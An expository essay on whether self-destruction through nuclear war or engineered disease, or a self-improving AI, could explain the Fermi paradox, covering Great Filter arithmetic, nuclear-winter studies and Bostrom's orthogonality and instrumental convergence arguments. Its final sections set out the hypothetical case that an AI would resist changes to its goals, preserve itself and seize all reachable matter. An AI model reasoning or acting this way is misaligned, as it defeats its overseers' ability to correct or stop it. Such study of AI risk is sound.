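# Self-improving AI and war as explanations of the Fermi paradox

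## The silent sky and what a filter must do

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the apparent ease of spreading through the Galaxy and the absence of any sign that anyone has done so. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1950 asked colleagues at the Los Alamos laboratory where everybody was. The Galaxy has more than a hundred billion stars, many of them older than the Sun, and planets are common. If even a small share of those planets produced a technological species, some of those species had a very long head start on ours.

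People have proposed dozens of explanations, and in two of them the cause is technology. In the first, civilisations destroy themselves by war, disease or similar means before they leave home. In the second, they build self-improving AI, which can design more capable versions of itself without its makers' help, and the AI destroys or displaces them. Whether either could explain an empty sky depends on how empty the sky is and how many civilisations the explanation has to cover.

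### Crossing the Galaxy

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) turned Fermi's question into an argument that starts from what Hart called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now. Suppose a civilisation sends expeditions to its hundred nearest stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and each colony later sends out its own. With no stops, the frontier passes through most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If each colony waits about as long as a voyage takes before launching the next one, the time roughly doubles. The fuel is also manageable. Hart estimated that a fusion-powered ship would set out with about nine times its own weight in hydrogen, enough to speed up and then slow down.

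At 1% of light speed, the same arithmetic gives about 13 million years, including pauses. The Galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so the crossing takes roughly 1/8,000 of that time at the higher speed and 1/800 at the lower.

In *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981), the Catalan translation of a 1980 paper, the mathematician Frank Tipler described uncrewed probes that mine asteroids and comets for material and build copies of themselves, which then fly on to the next stars. With 5 light years between stars, a speed of 5% of light and a century of building at each stop, the probes would explore the Galaxy in 4 million years. With the chemical rockets of 1980, at 0.03% of light speed, they would need 300 million years. Tipler thought that the rockets were already good enough and that only a computer of roughly human intelligence was missing. The astronomer Jason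 Wright calculated that even probes no faster than the Voyager spacecraft could reach every star within 2 billion years, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes*.

Fact A could be explained if other civilisations arose too recently to have reached Earth, but that would be a remarkable coincidence. Hart divided the Galaxy's history into about 5,000 blocks of 2 million years, each roughly the time a civilisation needs to get here. The first species able and willing to travel would have to have appeared only after all those blocks had passed, and humanity less than one block later.

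Some astronomers doubt that there is a paradox at all. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) attributes much of the puzzle to the unjustified assertion that we would have noticed aliens by now if they existed. For radio signals this seems right. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* that searches have covered a tiny part of the possible frequencies, powers and places, so their failure is very weak evidence that nobody in the Galaxy is transmitting. The doubt is weaker for expanders, civilisations of organisms or machines that spread between stars and take over what they reach, because one of those should have arrived by now. In some models colonisation stalls and leaves large regions untouched, and a small outpost in the asteroid belt could escape notice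 even today. The case against expanders is therefore not conclusive, but it is much stronger than the case from radio silence, and it is the one that matters here.

### The chain of steps

The economist Robin Hanson recast the paradox as a question about probabilities. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, lists nine steps from dead matter to an expander:

1. a suitable star system
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
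3. simple cells
4. complex cells
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. humanity's present stage
9. an explosion of colonisation

Since nobody seems to have completed step nine, at least one step must be far harder than it looks. The Great Filter is the step or steps that stop nearly all lifeless matter from becoming a civilisation that expands visibly.

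Hanson also estimated the filter's size. Our past light cone contains every place and time from which light could have reached us by now. The chances that an expansion began at each of these points, early enough to have arrived, cannot add up to much more than one, or we would probably have encountered an expansion. Divided among the stars of the visible universe, that total gives each star a chance of about 10⁻²² or less. A modest number of moderately hard steps can produce a chance this small. Hanson's illustration has eleven steps, made up of nine biological ones, the right star and planet, and a species that does not soon destroy itself. A one-in-a-hundred chance at each step gives 10⁻²².

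An early filter acts before a species reaches humanity's present stage, and a late filter acts afterwards. If the hard steps were the origin of life or of complex cells, humanity has already passed them. If they are still ahead of us, something stops almost every species like ours, and we have no particular reason to expect to be an exception. This is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom hoped that probes would find Mars sterile, as *The Great Filter* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) recounts. Life that arose there independently would suggest that the first steps are easy, which would make a late filter more likely.

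We would also expect to observe different things in the two cases. If there is a late filter close to our own stage, Wilman and colleagues expect many planets with signs of life but few or none with technosignatures, which are observable evidence of technology such as radio signals or waste heat from large-scale energy use. There could also be several filters of similar strength, some behind us and some ahead.

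A collapse can act as a late filter only if it is close to final, with nobody rebuilding afterwards. Centauri Dreams' *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (2008) relays Bostrom's example of the fall of Rome, from which Europe took about a thousand years to recover. That is a short delay for a civilisation that might last for millions of years.

Earth's history is a poor guide to which steps were hard, because observers can exist only where every earlier step succeeded. Hanson illustrates this selection effect with a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so the burglar nearly always fails. In the rare hours when all five open, the last three take on average 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, although the fifth is a hundred times harder than the third. The time a hard step took on Earth therefore reveals almost nothing about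 how hard it was. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) question whether any steps were hard, and suggest that the timing of evolution may have depended on when the planet's surface became habitable for complex life.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason from the fact that one exists, and two rules are common. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), one reasons as if one were a random draw from the observers who actually exist in one's reference class, the group one counts oneself among. SSA favours hypotheses on which a larger share of those observers would see what we see, and a larger number of observers does not by itself make a hypothesis more likely. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), one gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers in one's situation exist. If one hypothesis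 puts a thousand civilisations at our stage and an otherwise equally likely one puts a single civilisation there, SIA favours the first by about a thousand to one.

### How strong a late filter must be

Let N be the number of civilisations that have reached our stage, counting only those early enough and near enough that we would have seen them by now if they had expanded. Let s be the chance that any one of them becomes an expander. If their fates are independent, the chance that none expands is (1 − s)^N, which is very nearly exp(−Ns) for small s. Ns is the expected number of expanders, and the chance of seeing none falls exponentially as that number grows.

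| Civilisations at our stage (N) | Chance of an empty sky if 1 in 100 expands | Chance if 1 in a million expands | Value of s that gives an even chance of an empty sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 1 in 22,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,400 |
| A million | about 10⁻⁴³⁴³ | 37% | 1 in 1.4 million |
| A billion | effectively zero | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ | 1 in 1.4 billion |

A catastrophe that stopped 99 in every 100 civilisations would be a poor explanation of the Fermi paradox. Even if there were only a thousand civilisations, about ten would survive it.

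Nobody knows N. Participants at the first scientific meeting on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, in 1961, guessed that the Galaxy holds between a thousand and a hundred million civilisations. *Eternity in six hours*, a study of spreading between galaxies, notes that intelligence on one world in a billion would still give the Milky Way hundreds of intelligent species. Even if N were a billion, Hanson's 10²² stars would hold only about one civilisation per hundred galaxies the size of ours. How many of those civilisations could have reached us by now depends on how fast they expand between galaxies. N may also be close to zero because life or intelligence is rare, in which case no late filter is needed to explain the silence.

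### The trouble with exceptions

Hart made the same point without the formula. If the inhabitants of Vega III preferred spiritual contemplation to space travel, that might explain why they stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but not why they stayed there in 599,000 BC or later, when their culture may have changed. Nor would it explain why the civilisations of Procyon, Sirius or Altair stayed at home. An explanation based on what aliens choose has to hold for every species, at all times after it becomes capable of space travel.

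The monocultural fallacy, as Wright and colleagues call it, is the error of applying an account that might fit one culture of one species to every culture of every species in the Galaxy. One could reply that the account has few cases to cover because only a few species ever arose. Wright and colleagues observe that this reply concedes Hart's conclusion that intelligent life is rare.

A filter must also hold for every member of a civilisation, because one exception is probably enough to defeat it. In a 1996 mailing-list discussion, one participant suggested that advanced societies might satisfy their urge to explore inside software. Hanson (1996), in *The Great Filter*, an early message in that discussion, answered that even people absorbed in virtual worlds would want more hardware, and saw no reason why *every* member of every such society should lack interest in gaining more matter and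 energy.

Extinction is a better explanation than contemplation in one respect, because it has to happen only once per species, whereas a contemplative species could change its mind in any century. But it must still happen to nearly every species. Hart accepted that one or two civilisations might have destroyed themselves in a nuclear war, but thought it implausible that 10,000 had all done so. By the formula, 10,000 civilisations leave at least an even chance of an empty sky only if each has less than about a 1 in 14,000 chance of expanding.

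Hanson imagined that only one world in a million at our stage escapes nuclear war or ecological disaster. This would account for six of the twenty-two factors of ten in the filter, leaving sixteen to explain.

None of this rules out a late filter, because the formula assumes that s is known and that civilisations' fates are independent, and both assumptions can fail. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a law that stops every civilisation, and a 90% chance to a world in which one in a hundred expands. If they are sure there have been a million civilisations, an empty sky should leave them almost certain that the law holds, because it would be extremely unlikely otherwise. The calculation counts against a filter made of separate misfortunes. A single cause that arises from physics, or from something every technological species must do, could stop enough civilisations to explain the silence,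 and anyone who proposes a late filter needs to say what that cause is.

### Two candidates and two questions

The war-and-extinction filter is the hypothesis that technological civilisations destroy themselves before they spread, with nuclear war and pandemics as the usual examples of how. Hanson quotes a version by the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, in which the sky stays quiet because a species either destroys itself with nuclear weapons or survives by giving up its territorial and aggressive habits, which leaves it with little interest in a galactic empire. Hanson objected that nobody had given a reason to expect this to happen as reliably as the explanation requires, and that there is no known correlation between a wish to colonise and a tendency to fight. The hypothesis also leaves little time for self-destruction, since a war would probably have to come before the species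 had scattered across its own planetary system.

Self-improving AI entered the discussion almost as soon as the Great Filter had a name. In September 1996 a correspondent called Hara Ra suggested that the filter might lie ahead, in ruthless AI systems that nobody could contain. Hanson (1996), in *Re: The Great Filter*, replied that a filter wholly in the future would leave humanity about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of ever starting a wave of colonisation. In 2024 the astronomer Michael Garrett made the idea more specific. As Wilman and colleagues summarise his argument, AI develops much faster than spaceflight, so a species meets superintelligent AI while it still lives on one planet, and may last only 100 to 200 years as a technological civilisation. With otherwise optimistic assumptions, that lifetime implies one or two civilisations transmitting by radio in the Galaxy today. The hypothesis is appealing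 because it might give one cause that applies to many civilisations. If an AI with almost any goal would have a use for more matter and energy, the danger would not depend much on the culture of the species that built it.

Discussions of AI and war often treat what ends the makers and what leaves the sky empty as the same question. A war that kills everyone would explain both, because nobody remains to travel. If an AI kills its makers, the sky may still not be empty, because the AI remains and could travel itself. The calculation therefore uses s for the chance of an expander of either kind. Garrett's argument concerns how long the makers survive. Wilman and colleagues accept that the threat to the makers may be real, but find the implications for the Fermi paradox "less clear-cut" because it is more speculative whether such an AI would also endanger itself.

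Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, expects populations to dwindle and machines to take over their work, and asks why, in that case, we do not see machines and AIs colonising the Galaxy. Dougan proposes that machines never become conscious and remain tools, which stop working once their makers are gone. Hart's demand applies to this answer too, so it has to be true of very nearly every machine that any civilisation ever left running.

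## Self-destruction by war and disease

The first astronomers to search for signals from other civilisations worried that most of the senders might be dead. In 1961 Frank Drake wrote an equation for the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that can communicate. It multiplies the rate at which suitable stars form by a series of fractions (the share with planets, the share of those with life, and so on) and by L, the average number of years a civilisation can communicate. Drake thought the terms before L multiplied to about one per year. His estimate of the number of civilisations was therefore the same as his estimate of L, 10,000, as *The Drake Equation as a Function of Spectral Type and Time* (2017) recounts.

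The German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner argued that L might be short. According to Time magazine, he reasoned that a fight for supremacy and a desire for an easy life drive science and technology. He thought the first could ruin a civilisation through war, and the second through physical or mental decline. He expected a technological society to last perhaps a few thousand years. Because that is short compared with the billions of years of evolution before it, neighbouring societies would rarely be active at the same time, and he estimated that there were only about ten civilised communities within 1,000 light-years of Earth. In a later paper, von Hoerner suggested that a technological society might end more gently, with other interests replacing science and technology.

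The Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan took up the question in a 1966 textbook. They agreed that L was the most important uncertainty, but *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) also credits them with the hopeful point that a few very long-lived civilisations could raise the average enormously. If 99 civilisations in 100 last a thousand years and the hundredth lasts 100 million, the mean is about a million years. *The Drake Equation at 60* (2021) reports that Shklovskii later gave up on the search because he had come to believe that civilisations promptly destroy themselves, and that von Hoerner and two other early supporters of the search, John Billingham and Barney Oliver, thought as many as 99% might do so.

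The people who proposed this explanation were living through the Cold War, which may explain why they thought of nuclear war first, though it doesn't make them wrong. The larger difficulty is that L, the average lifetime of a transmitting civilisation, is the wrong quantity for explaining an empty Galaxy. An average of a few thousand years would explain why few civilisations are transmitting today. But whether the Galaxy is empty depends on the share of civilisations that ever spread beyond their home, and a self-destruction rate of even 99% would be far too low to keep it empty.

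### Nuclear war

A nuclear explosion kills first by heat, blast and radiation. The heat ignites buildings kilometres away, and damage from the blast wave starts more fires. Where there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose strong column of rising hot air carries soot upwards. Rain and settling clear soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years, spread around the world and block sunlight. In the resulting nuclear winter, the land cools, rainfall changes and harvests fail, including in countries that took no part in the war.

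In 2022 climate, crop and fisheries scientists estimated the famine that would follow six such wars. They simulated adding 5 to 150 million tonnes of soot to the stratosphere, then fed the resulting temperature, rainfall and sunlight into models of the main crops and ocean fishing. From these they worked out how many calories each country would have in the second year, once its food stores had run out. The figures below assume that international food trade has stopped and that people eat half the grain normally fed to livestock.

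| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies against Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, the average temperature over farmland falls by almost 15 °C at its worst, and crops provide about 90% fewer calories. The disruption lasts for about a decade. There would still be food for more than a billion of the 6.7 billion people in the calculation. Australia does much better than most countries, because wheat would provide almost half its calories and its wheat harvest holds up. The calculation leaves out some things that would make matters worse, such as fallout and shortages of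 fuel and fertiliser, and others that would help, such as greenhouses, mushrooms and protein from microbes.

Whether so much soot would reach the stratosphere is in dispute. The most recent official assessment, the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), gives no forecast. Its committee did no modelling, and its remit excluded fallout. The committee traced the effects of nuclear war from the explosions to society and found that uncertainties accumulate at every step. Fires are among the most uncertain steps, because nobody knows well how much there is to burn in a modern city or how rubble burns. The committee proposed that future modelling start from exchanges of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads and from a single detonation, and judged that a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. The largest proposed exchange is less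 than half the size of the 4,400-weapon war.

Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found that a nuclear war would cool the planet severely, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly doubted it. The existing studies largely agree that a great deal of soot at high altitude would cause substantial cooling, but they disagree about how much soot would get there. Ross sides with the university researchers and thinks the laboratories have a stake in the answer. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

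This dispute does not matter much for the Fermi paradox, because humanity could survive in either case. Most of the species probably outlives the war if the weapons laboratories are right. If the university researchers are right, most people die, but a large population could still be alive a decade later. Another species could build far bigger arsenals or live on a planet with no equivalent of Australia, but war would explain the paradox only if nearly every species had been less fortunate than we are.

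### Disease

Natural pandemics are unlikely to cause extinction. Microbes have ended some societies without advanced technology, but an epidemic tends to slow as the population shrinks and fewer hosts remain to infect. An engineered pathogen might be worse. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James, 2015) gives the example of a mousepox virus to which researchers added a gene that shuts down a mouse's immune system. The modified virus killed every infected mouse, including vaccinated ones. Stevens and colleagues think a similar change to smallpox would be devastating but would probably leave survivors. They consider extinction more plausible if further changes let a virus pass between species.

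Far more people could also carry out such an attack. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, counts about two people who can end civilisation with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. In the eight years to 2015, more than 1.5 million people published scientific papers on genetic techniques, and almost 180,000 of them published five or more. Most could not make a civilisation-ending pathogen today, but Sotos worries that a few more advances could give thousands of them the means. Accidents are also a risk, and Sotos notes that a microbe from a laboratory's stores caused a worldwide pandemic in the late 1970s.

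Mirror bacteria might threaten most species, whereas even a perfect human pathogen would leave most others alone. The proteins and DNA of all known life have a fixed handedness, as gloves do, and a mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite versions. Nobody has built one. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium could perhaps infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it. In 2024 a group of scientists, including some who had once hoped to make such cells, called for nobody to do so. It is uncertain how far the bacteria would spread, because many of the nutrients they met would have the wrong handedness for them. But any biochemistry with a fixed handedness has a mirror image, so the danger presumably isn't limited to Earth.

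### Survivors and successors

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom distinguishes between endurable disasters, which the victims can recover from, and terminal ones, which destroy or permanently cripple them. Only terminal disasters help much to explain an empty Galaxy. The loss of electricity, cities and states would be endurable if people rebuilt them within ten thousand years, or even a million.

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated collapse and recovery in ten possible futures for humanity, each lasting a thousand years. In their model, technology grows a little every year while resources shrink. Society collapses when resources run out or a random catastrophe strikes. It then loses part of its technology, lies dormant for some years, and restarts with some fraction of its original resources. In a high-risk future called Sword of Damocles,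 the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.5%, each collapse destroys 60% of the technology, and recovery takes about 50 years. Across the ten futures, civilisation is active 38% to 100% of the time.

Blanco and colleagues suggest that we may hear nothing because many civilisations are dormant for much of their lives. Dormancy could help to explain radio silence, but it does little to explain why we see no civilisations spreading through space. A civilisation that is active 38% of the time still has 380,000 active years in every million, and it may need only one active period to send out its first ships. The percentages also don't show how often a collapse is final, because they come from a model in which civilisations always recover and most of the parameters were chosen to fit each scenario.

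Their results do point to a reason why it might not. The outcomes depended most on how quickly a society uses up its resources and how much of them it gets back after a collapse. If the first industrial society burns the easily reached coal and oil, a later one may never get past farming, so a collapse could end industry for good even if people survived. This is far from certain even on Earth, where survivors could salvage refined metal from the ruins and still get energy from wood, water and wind.

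If the disaster does kill everyone, another intelligent species might evolve. Von Hoerner allowed for this, and expected some civilisations to destroy only the higher forms of life, so that new civilisations could arise from the lower forms that survived. Humans appeared about 66 million years after the dinosaurs died out, which is a short time in a Galaxy 10 billion years old. If intelligence evolves readily, one planet could produce several civilisations in turn, and the filter would have to stop them all. If it evolves only rarely, a successor may never appear, but there would also have been few civilisations to begin with, and their rarity would explain much of the paradox.

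Settling other worlds would make extinction much less likely. Sotos treats each inhabited planet as a separate civilisation, because there is no reason to assume that one attack would reach them all. If each of ten worlds has a 90% chance of destroying itself, and their fates are independent, the chance that all ten do is 35%. For a hundred worlds, the chance is about 1 in 38,000, and any survivors could resettle the dead worlds. The first base on a neighbouring planet wouldn't bring this safety, since it might depend on supplies from home for centuries. Spaceflight also brings new weapons. Stevens and colleagues mention asteroids, which a spacefaring species could steer at its enemies to do far more damage than nuclear warheads. But once a species has self-sufficient settlements around several stars, years of travel apart, a war or plague seems unlikely to destroy them all.

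### The ones that get through

In *Don't fear the Filter*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) argued that people who see the Great Filter in familiar dangers underestimate how strong it must be. Global warming might destroy a hundred million, or even nine hundred million, of every billion civilisations, but it will not destroy all but one. The same is true of nuclear war, because some species will have a single government, will have evolved from cautious, solitary animals, or will simply be lucky for a few centuries. Our failure to detect other civilisations is therefore little reason to fear such dangers more, though they may still be well worth preventing.

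*The Great Filter isn't magic either* considers estimates of the risk of nuclear war of 5%, 10% and 20%, all far too small for a filter, which needs a figure more like 99.99%. A study could lower the estimate and still make nuclear war a better candidate if it showed that earlier studies had missed important facts, because the true risk could then be further from anyone's guess. A study that raised the estimate to 20% and left little doubt about it would make nuclear war a worse candidate.

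The best reply to Alexander is that the disasters may have a common cause. Technology that can destroy a civilisation might always become cheap before spaceflight does, even for a species that is not unusually warlike. Sotos makes this case for biotechnology. Anything that evolved must have something like genes, and since no copying process is perfect, it will suffer from something like genetic disease. A species that wants to stay alive will learn to treat those diseases, and the same knowledge will let it cause them. Travel between stars is much harder, so the species will be able to make the weapon while all its members still live on one planet, and after ordinary medicine has made its population large, dense and mobile.

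Sotos uses E for the number of people or groups who could end civilisation, and P for the chance that each one does so in a given year, on purpose or by accident. A civilisation's chance of surviving y years is then (1 − P)^(Ey), which is approximately exp(−EPy) when P is small. Half of all civilisations are gone after about 0.7/(EP) years. If E is a million and P is one in a billion, that is 700 years. After 56,000 years, which is eighty times as long, only one civilisation in 10²⁴ is left, a strong enough filter to explain the Fermi paradox.

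The weak point is the assumption that a civilisation stays exposed for 56,000 years, since the danger drops once it has self-sufficient settlements elsewhere. If it needs 1,000 years to found them, the same formula with the same numbers implies that 37% of civilisations survive. To cut the survivors to one in a million within 1,000 years, the danger would have to be about fourteen times greater, enough to destroy half of the remaining civilisations every 50 years. The explanation therefore works only if the weapon comes long before the starship or is extremely likely to go off.

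A civilisation could also develop defences. Sotos doubts that they would keep up, because there may be millions of possible attacks, each needing its own remedy, and a remedy is useless until somebody has detected the attack, manufactured enough doses and persuaded a government to act. These are good reasons to expect many civilisations to fail, but weaker reasons to expect almost all of them to. The calculation also gives every civilisation the same E and the same P. Sotos points out that differences between the people inside one civilisation shorten its life, since the most dangerous person matters most. Differences between civilisations, however, make it more likely that some survive. If one in a thousand finds a lasting defence, or watches its citizens closely enough that nobody can use the weapon, at least one in a thousand survives, however quickly the others die.

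The model also assumes that the first attack always succeeds, stops there, and counts a civilisation as finished when it can no longer communicate. Sotos describes an earlier model, by Cooper in 2013, that follows the population beyond the first attack. It starts with ten billion people, each with a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a germ that kills about half the population. The initial rate is a thousand attacks a year, yet extinction takes 8,000 years on average, presumably because a shrinking population contains fewer attackers.

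Biotechnology may not be the only common cause. Physics is the same everywhere, and it might allow a cheap and terrible weapon that nobody on Earth has thought of. Alexander's argument can't exclude this, since it concerns dangers whose strength we can roughly judge. But we can test little about a weapon that nobody can describe, and it would have to meet the same conditions on timing and uniformity as an engineered plague.

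Self-destruction explains well why the civilisations it stopped would stay invisible from far away. A species that dies out at home leaves nobody to travel, so the silence needs no further explanation unless a second intelligent species evolves there. The hypothesis is weak at explaining how many civilisations would be stopped this way.

### What dead civilisations leave behind

Civilizations that destroy themselves might leave some visible traces. Stevens and colleagues worked out what a telescope could see after several kinds of self-destruction, and for how long.

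| What happened | What might be visible | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Gamma rays, glowing air, damaged ozone, dust | Up to 5 years |
| Engineered disease | Gases from decaying bodies | 1 to 30 years |
| Runaway self-copying nanomachines | Dust and artificial deserts | More than 1,000 years |
| Industrial pollution | Gases such as CFCs, once common in refrigerators | 10 to 100,000 years |
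| Collisions between satellites | A ring of debris around the planet | Less than 100,000 years |
| Nuclear waste dumped in the star | Unusual elements in the starlight | More than 100,000 years |
| Destruction of the whole planet | A disc of debris around the star | Less than 100,000 years |

The flash of a nuclear war would be faint by astronomical standards. If every warhead on Earth exploded at once, the burst would look as bright as a nearby natural gamma-ray burst only to an observer about eight times as far away as the Sun, which is inside Saturn's orbit. The explosions would need at least a billion times as much energy to be visible from another star. Fallout would be easier to detect because it would make the upper atmosphere glow green for several years, but the dust of nuclear winter would hide some of the evidence. Asteroid impacts also raise dust, so astronomers would have to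 observe several of the signs in quick succession to identify a nuclear war.

A disease that killed everyone would leave a chemical trace. The decay of all human bodies would release about 100 million kilograms of methanethiol, a sulphur compound whose only known source is life. Sunlight breaks methanethiol down quickly, and the ethane this produces lasts for less than a year. If the disease also killed all animals, the gases would keep forming for about 30 years, giving astronomers a better chance of noticing them.

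Pollution lasts longer but is ambiguous, because living civilisations pollute too. Stevens and colleagues suggest checking which CFCs are present. Some break down quickly and others survive for tens of thousands of years, so an atmosphere with only the long-lived kinds would suggest that production had stopped. That could mean the civilisation had died out or that it had banned CFCs.

No one has found such ruins, but this is very weak evidence against the hypothesis. Suppose a million civilisations have destroyed themselves at random times over the past 10 billion years. If each left a trace that lasted five years, the chance that one is visible in the Galaxy today would be 1 in 2,000. If the traces lasted 100,000 years, about ten would be visible at any time, probably thousands of light-years from us. Stevens and colleagues expected the James Webb Space Telescope to study the atmospheres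 of Earth-like planets only out to about 30 light-years, and mainly around small stars.

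## Why a self-improving AI might seek control of everything in reach

A self-improving AI may outlast the species that built it, whereas a war that kills a species leaves nobody behind to act. What happens next depends on the AI's goal, meaning whatever result it chooses its actions to bring about, whether or not it has feelings about that result. According to one well-known argument, almost any goal would give the AI a reason to take control of all the matter and energy it could reach. The argument assumes that machines can improve themselves until they are far more capable than their makers, and that a machine of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal.

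### Machines that design better machines

The first premise comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. As early as 1951, Alan Turing thought that learning machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) recounts.

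Whether self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, treats this as a question about the returns on reinvested intelligence. Suppose that a machine's ability A grows at a rate proportional to Aᵖ. If p is 1, ability doubles at regular intervals. If p is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, until growth reaches a physical limit. If p is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. With p at one half and a first doubling that takes a year, a millionfold improvement takes about 2,500 years.

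Growth that slow would give the makers many chances to intervene. But 2,500 years is short compared with the 650,000 years that Hart's ships would need to cross the Galaxy. To matter for the Fermi paradox, the improvement only has to continue until machines can travel between stars without help.

AI companies already use their own systems to write code and help with research, which makes Good's first step look realistic. But this doesn't show whether the process would continue without people, how hard the later improvements will be, or what goals the resulting machine would have.

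### Any goal with any level of intelligence

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a mind much cleverer than ours need not have better aims, or even more interesting ones. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligent machine might devote itself to calculating the digits of pi or counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

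Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering unless it will happen on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be a brilliant planner. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being, a machine might fail to grasp them and still be very good at achieving its goals. There are a few limits on which goals can go with which levels of intelligence. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

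The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely, or that engineers who aim for one goal will get a random one. On its own, it also makes AI look like a poor candidate for a filter, because different species' AIs might have completely different goals, and Hart's objection to contemplative aliens would apply to them too. The next step in the argument is meant to show that different final goals lead to similar behaviour.

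### What helps with almost any goal

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the first detailed attempt to explain why a self-improving AI might seek control in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. A system that seeks goals would model its own workings and improve them. In doing so, it would clarify its goals and express them as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. Omohundro also expected such systems to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

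Omohundro called these tendencies drives. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge that the machine might struggle to resist. Most people have no drive to file a tax return, but they file one because not filing would get in the way of other things they want. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain subgoals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five such subgoals.

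The first is survival. An agent that survives can keep working towards a goal that extends into the future, so even a machine that placed no value on its own existence would usually have a reason to keep existing.

A self-improving AI would also have a reason to keep its present goals. An AI with the goal of making paperclips should expect fewer of them if somebody changes its goal to making staples. For software, keeping its goals may matter more than survival, because a program can copy itself and do without any particular copy. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as an AI that might adopt a new goal so that others could trust it to keep a bargain, or drop part of a goal that took more resources to store than it was likely to be worth.

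Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Once an agent has given up a goal, they reason, it no longer has that goal and so can't be neglecting the means to it. They may be right about rationality, but a machine that picks whichever action it predicts will produce the most paperclips will usually resist a change to its goal, whether or not accepting it would be irrational.

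Greater intelligence usually helps too, but it isn't always worth the resources it takes. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and then digests part of its brain. Bostrom thinks the incentive to become more intelligent is strongest for an AI that could become the first superintelligence, since it might then be able to shape everything that happens afterwards. The fourth subgoal is better technology, which would let the AI make more of whatever it values from the same materials. For an AI with no serious rivals, this would probably include self-copying probes like Tipler's.

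The last is resources. Bostrom thinks an AI would have reason to seek more of them even if it had enough computers to run on and no need to impress others, because advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backup copies and defences. Getting more would also take very little effort if, as he assumes, one successful self-copying probe could begin settling a large part of the observable universe. He expects a sphere of machinery to grow outwards from the home planet at some fraction of the speed of light.

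Bostrom notes, however, that a latecomer may have nothing to gain by setting out if rivals already hold the nearby resources. He adds that nobody fully understands how a superintelligence would act if it suspected that others existed.

### One planet, one star and one galaxy

One hypothetical AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible, each from one gram of iron. A second has the much more modest goal of making one particular paperclip as likely as possible to survive. The table compares what each could achieve with the resources of the Earth, the Sun and the Galaxy. The quantities of iron are rough estimates, and the chances of losing the paperclip are invented.

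| Resources | Paperclips the first AI could make | Chance that the second AI loses its paperclip |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth | 2 × 10²⁷ | 1 in 1,000 |
| The Sun | 3 × 10³⁰ | 1 in a million |
| The Galaxy | 10⁴¹ | 1 in a billion |

The first AI has a reason to expand because it could make more than a thousand times as many paperclips from the Sun as from the Earth, and tens of billions of times as many from the Galaxy as from the Sun. If it values every paperclip equally, it would accept a 99% chance of losing everything it has for a 1% chance of gaining the Galaxy.

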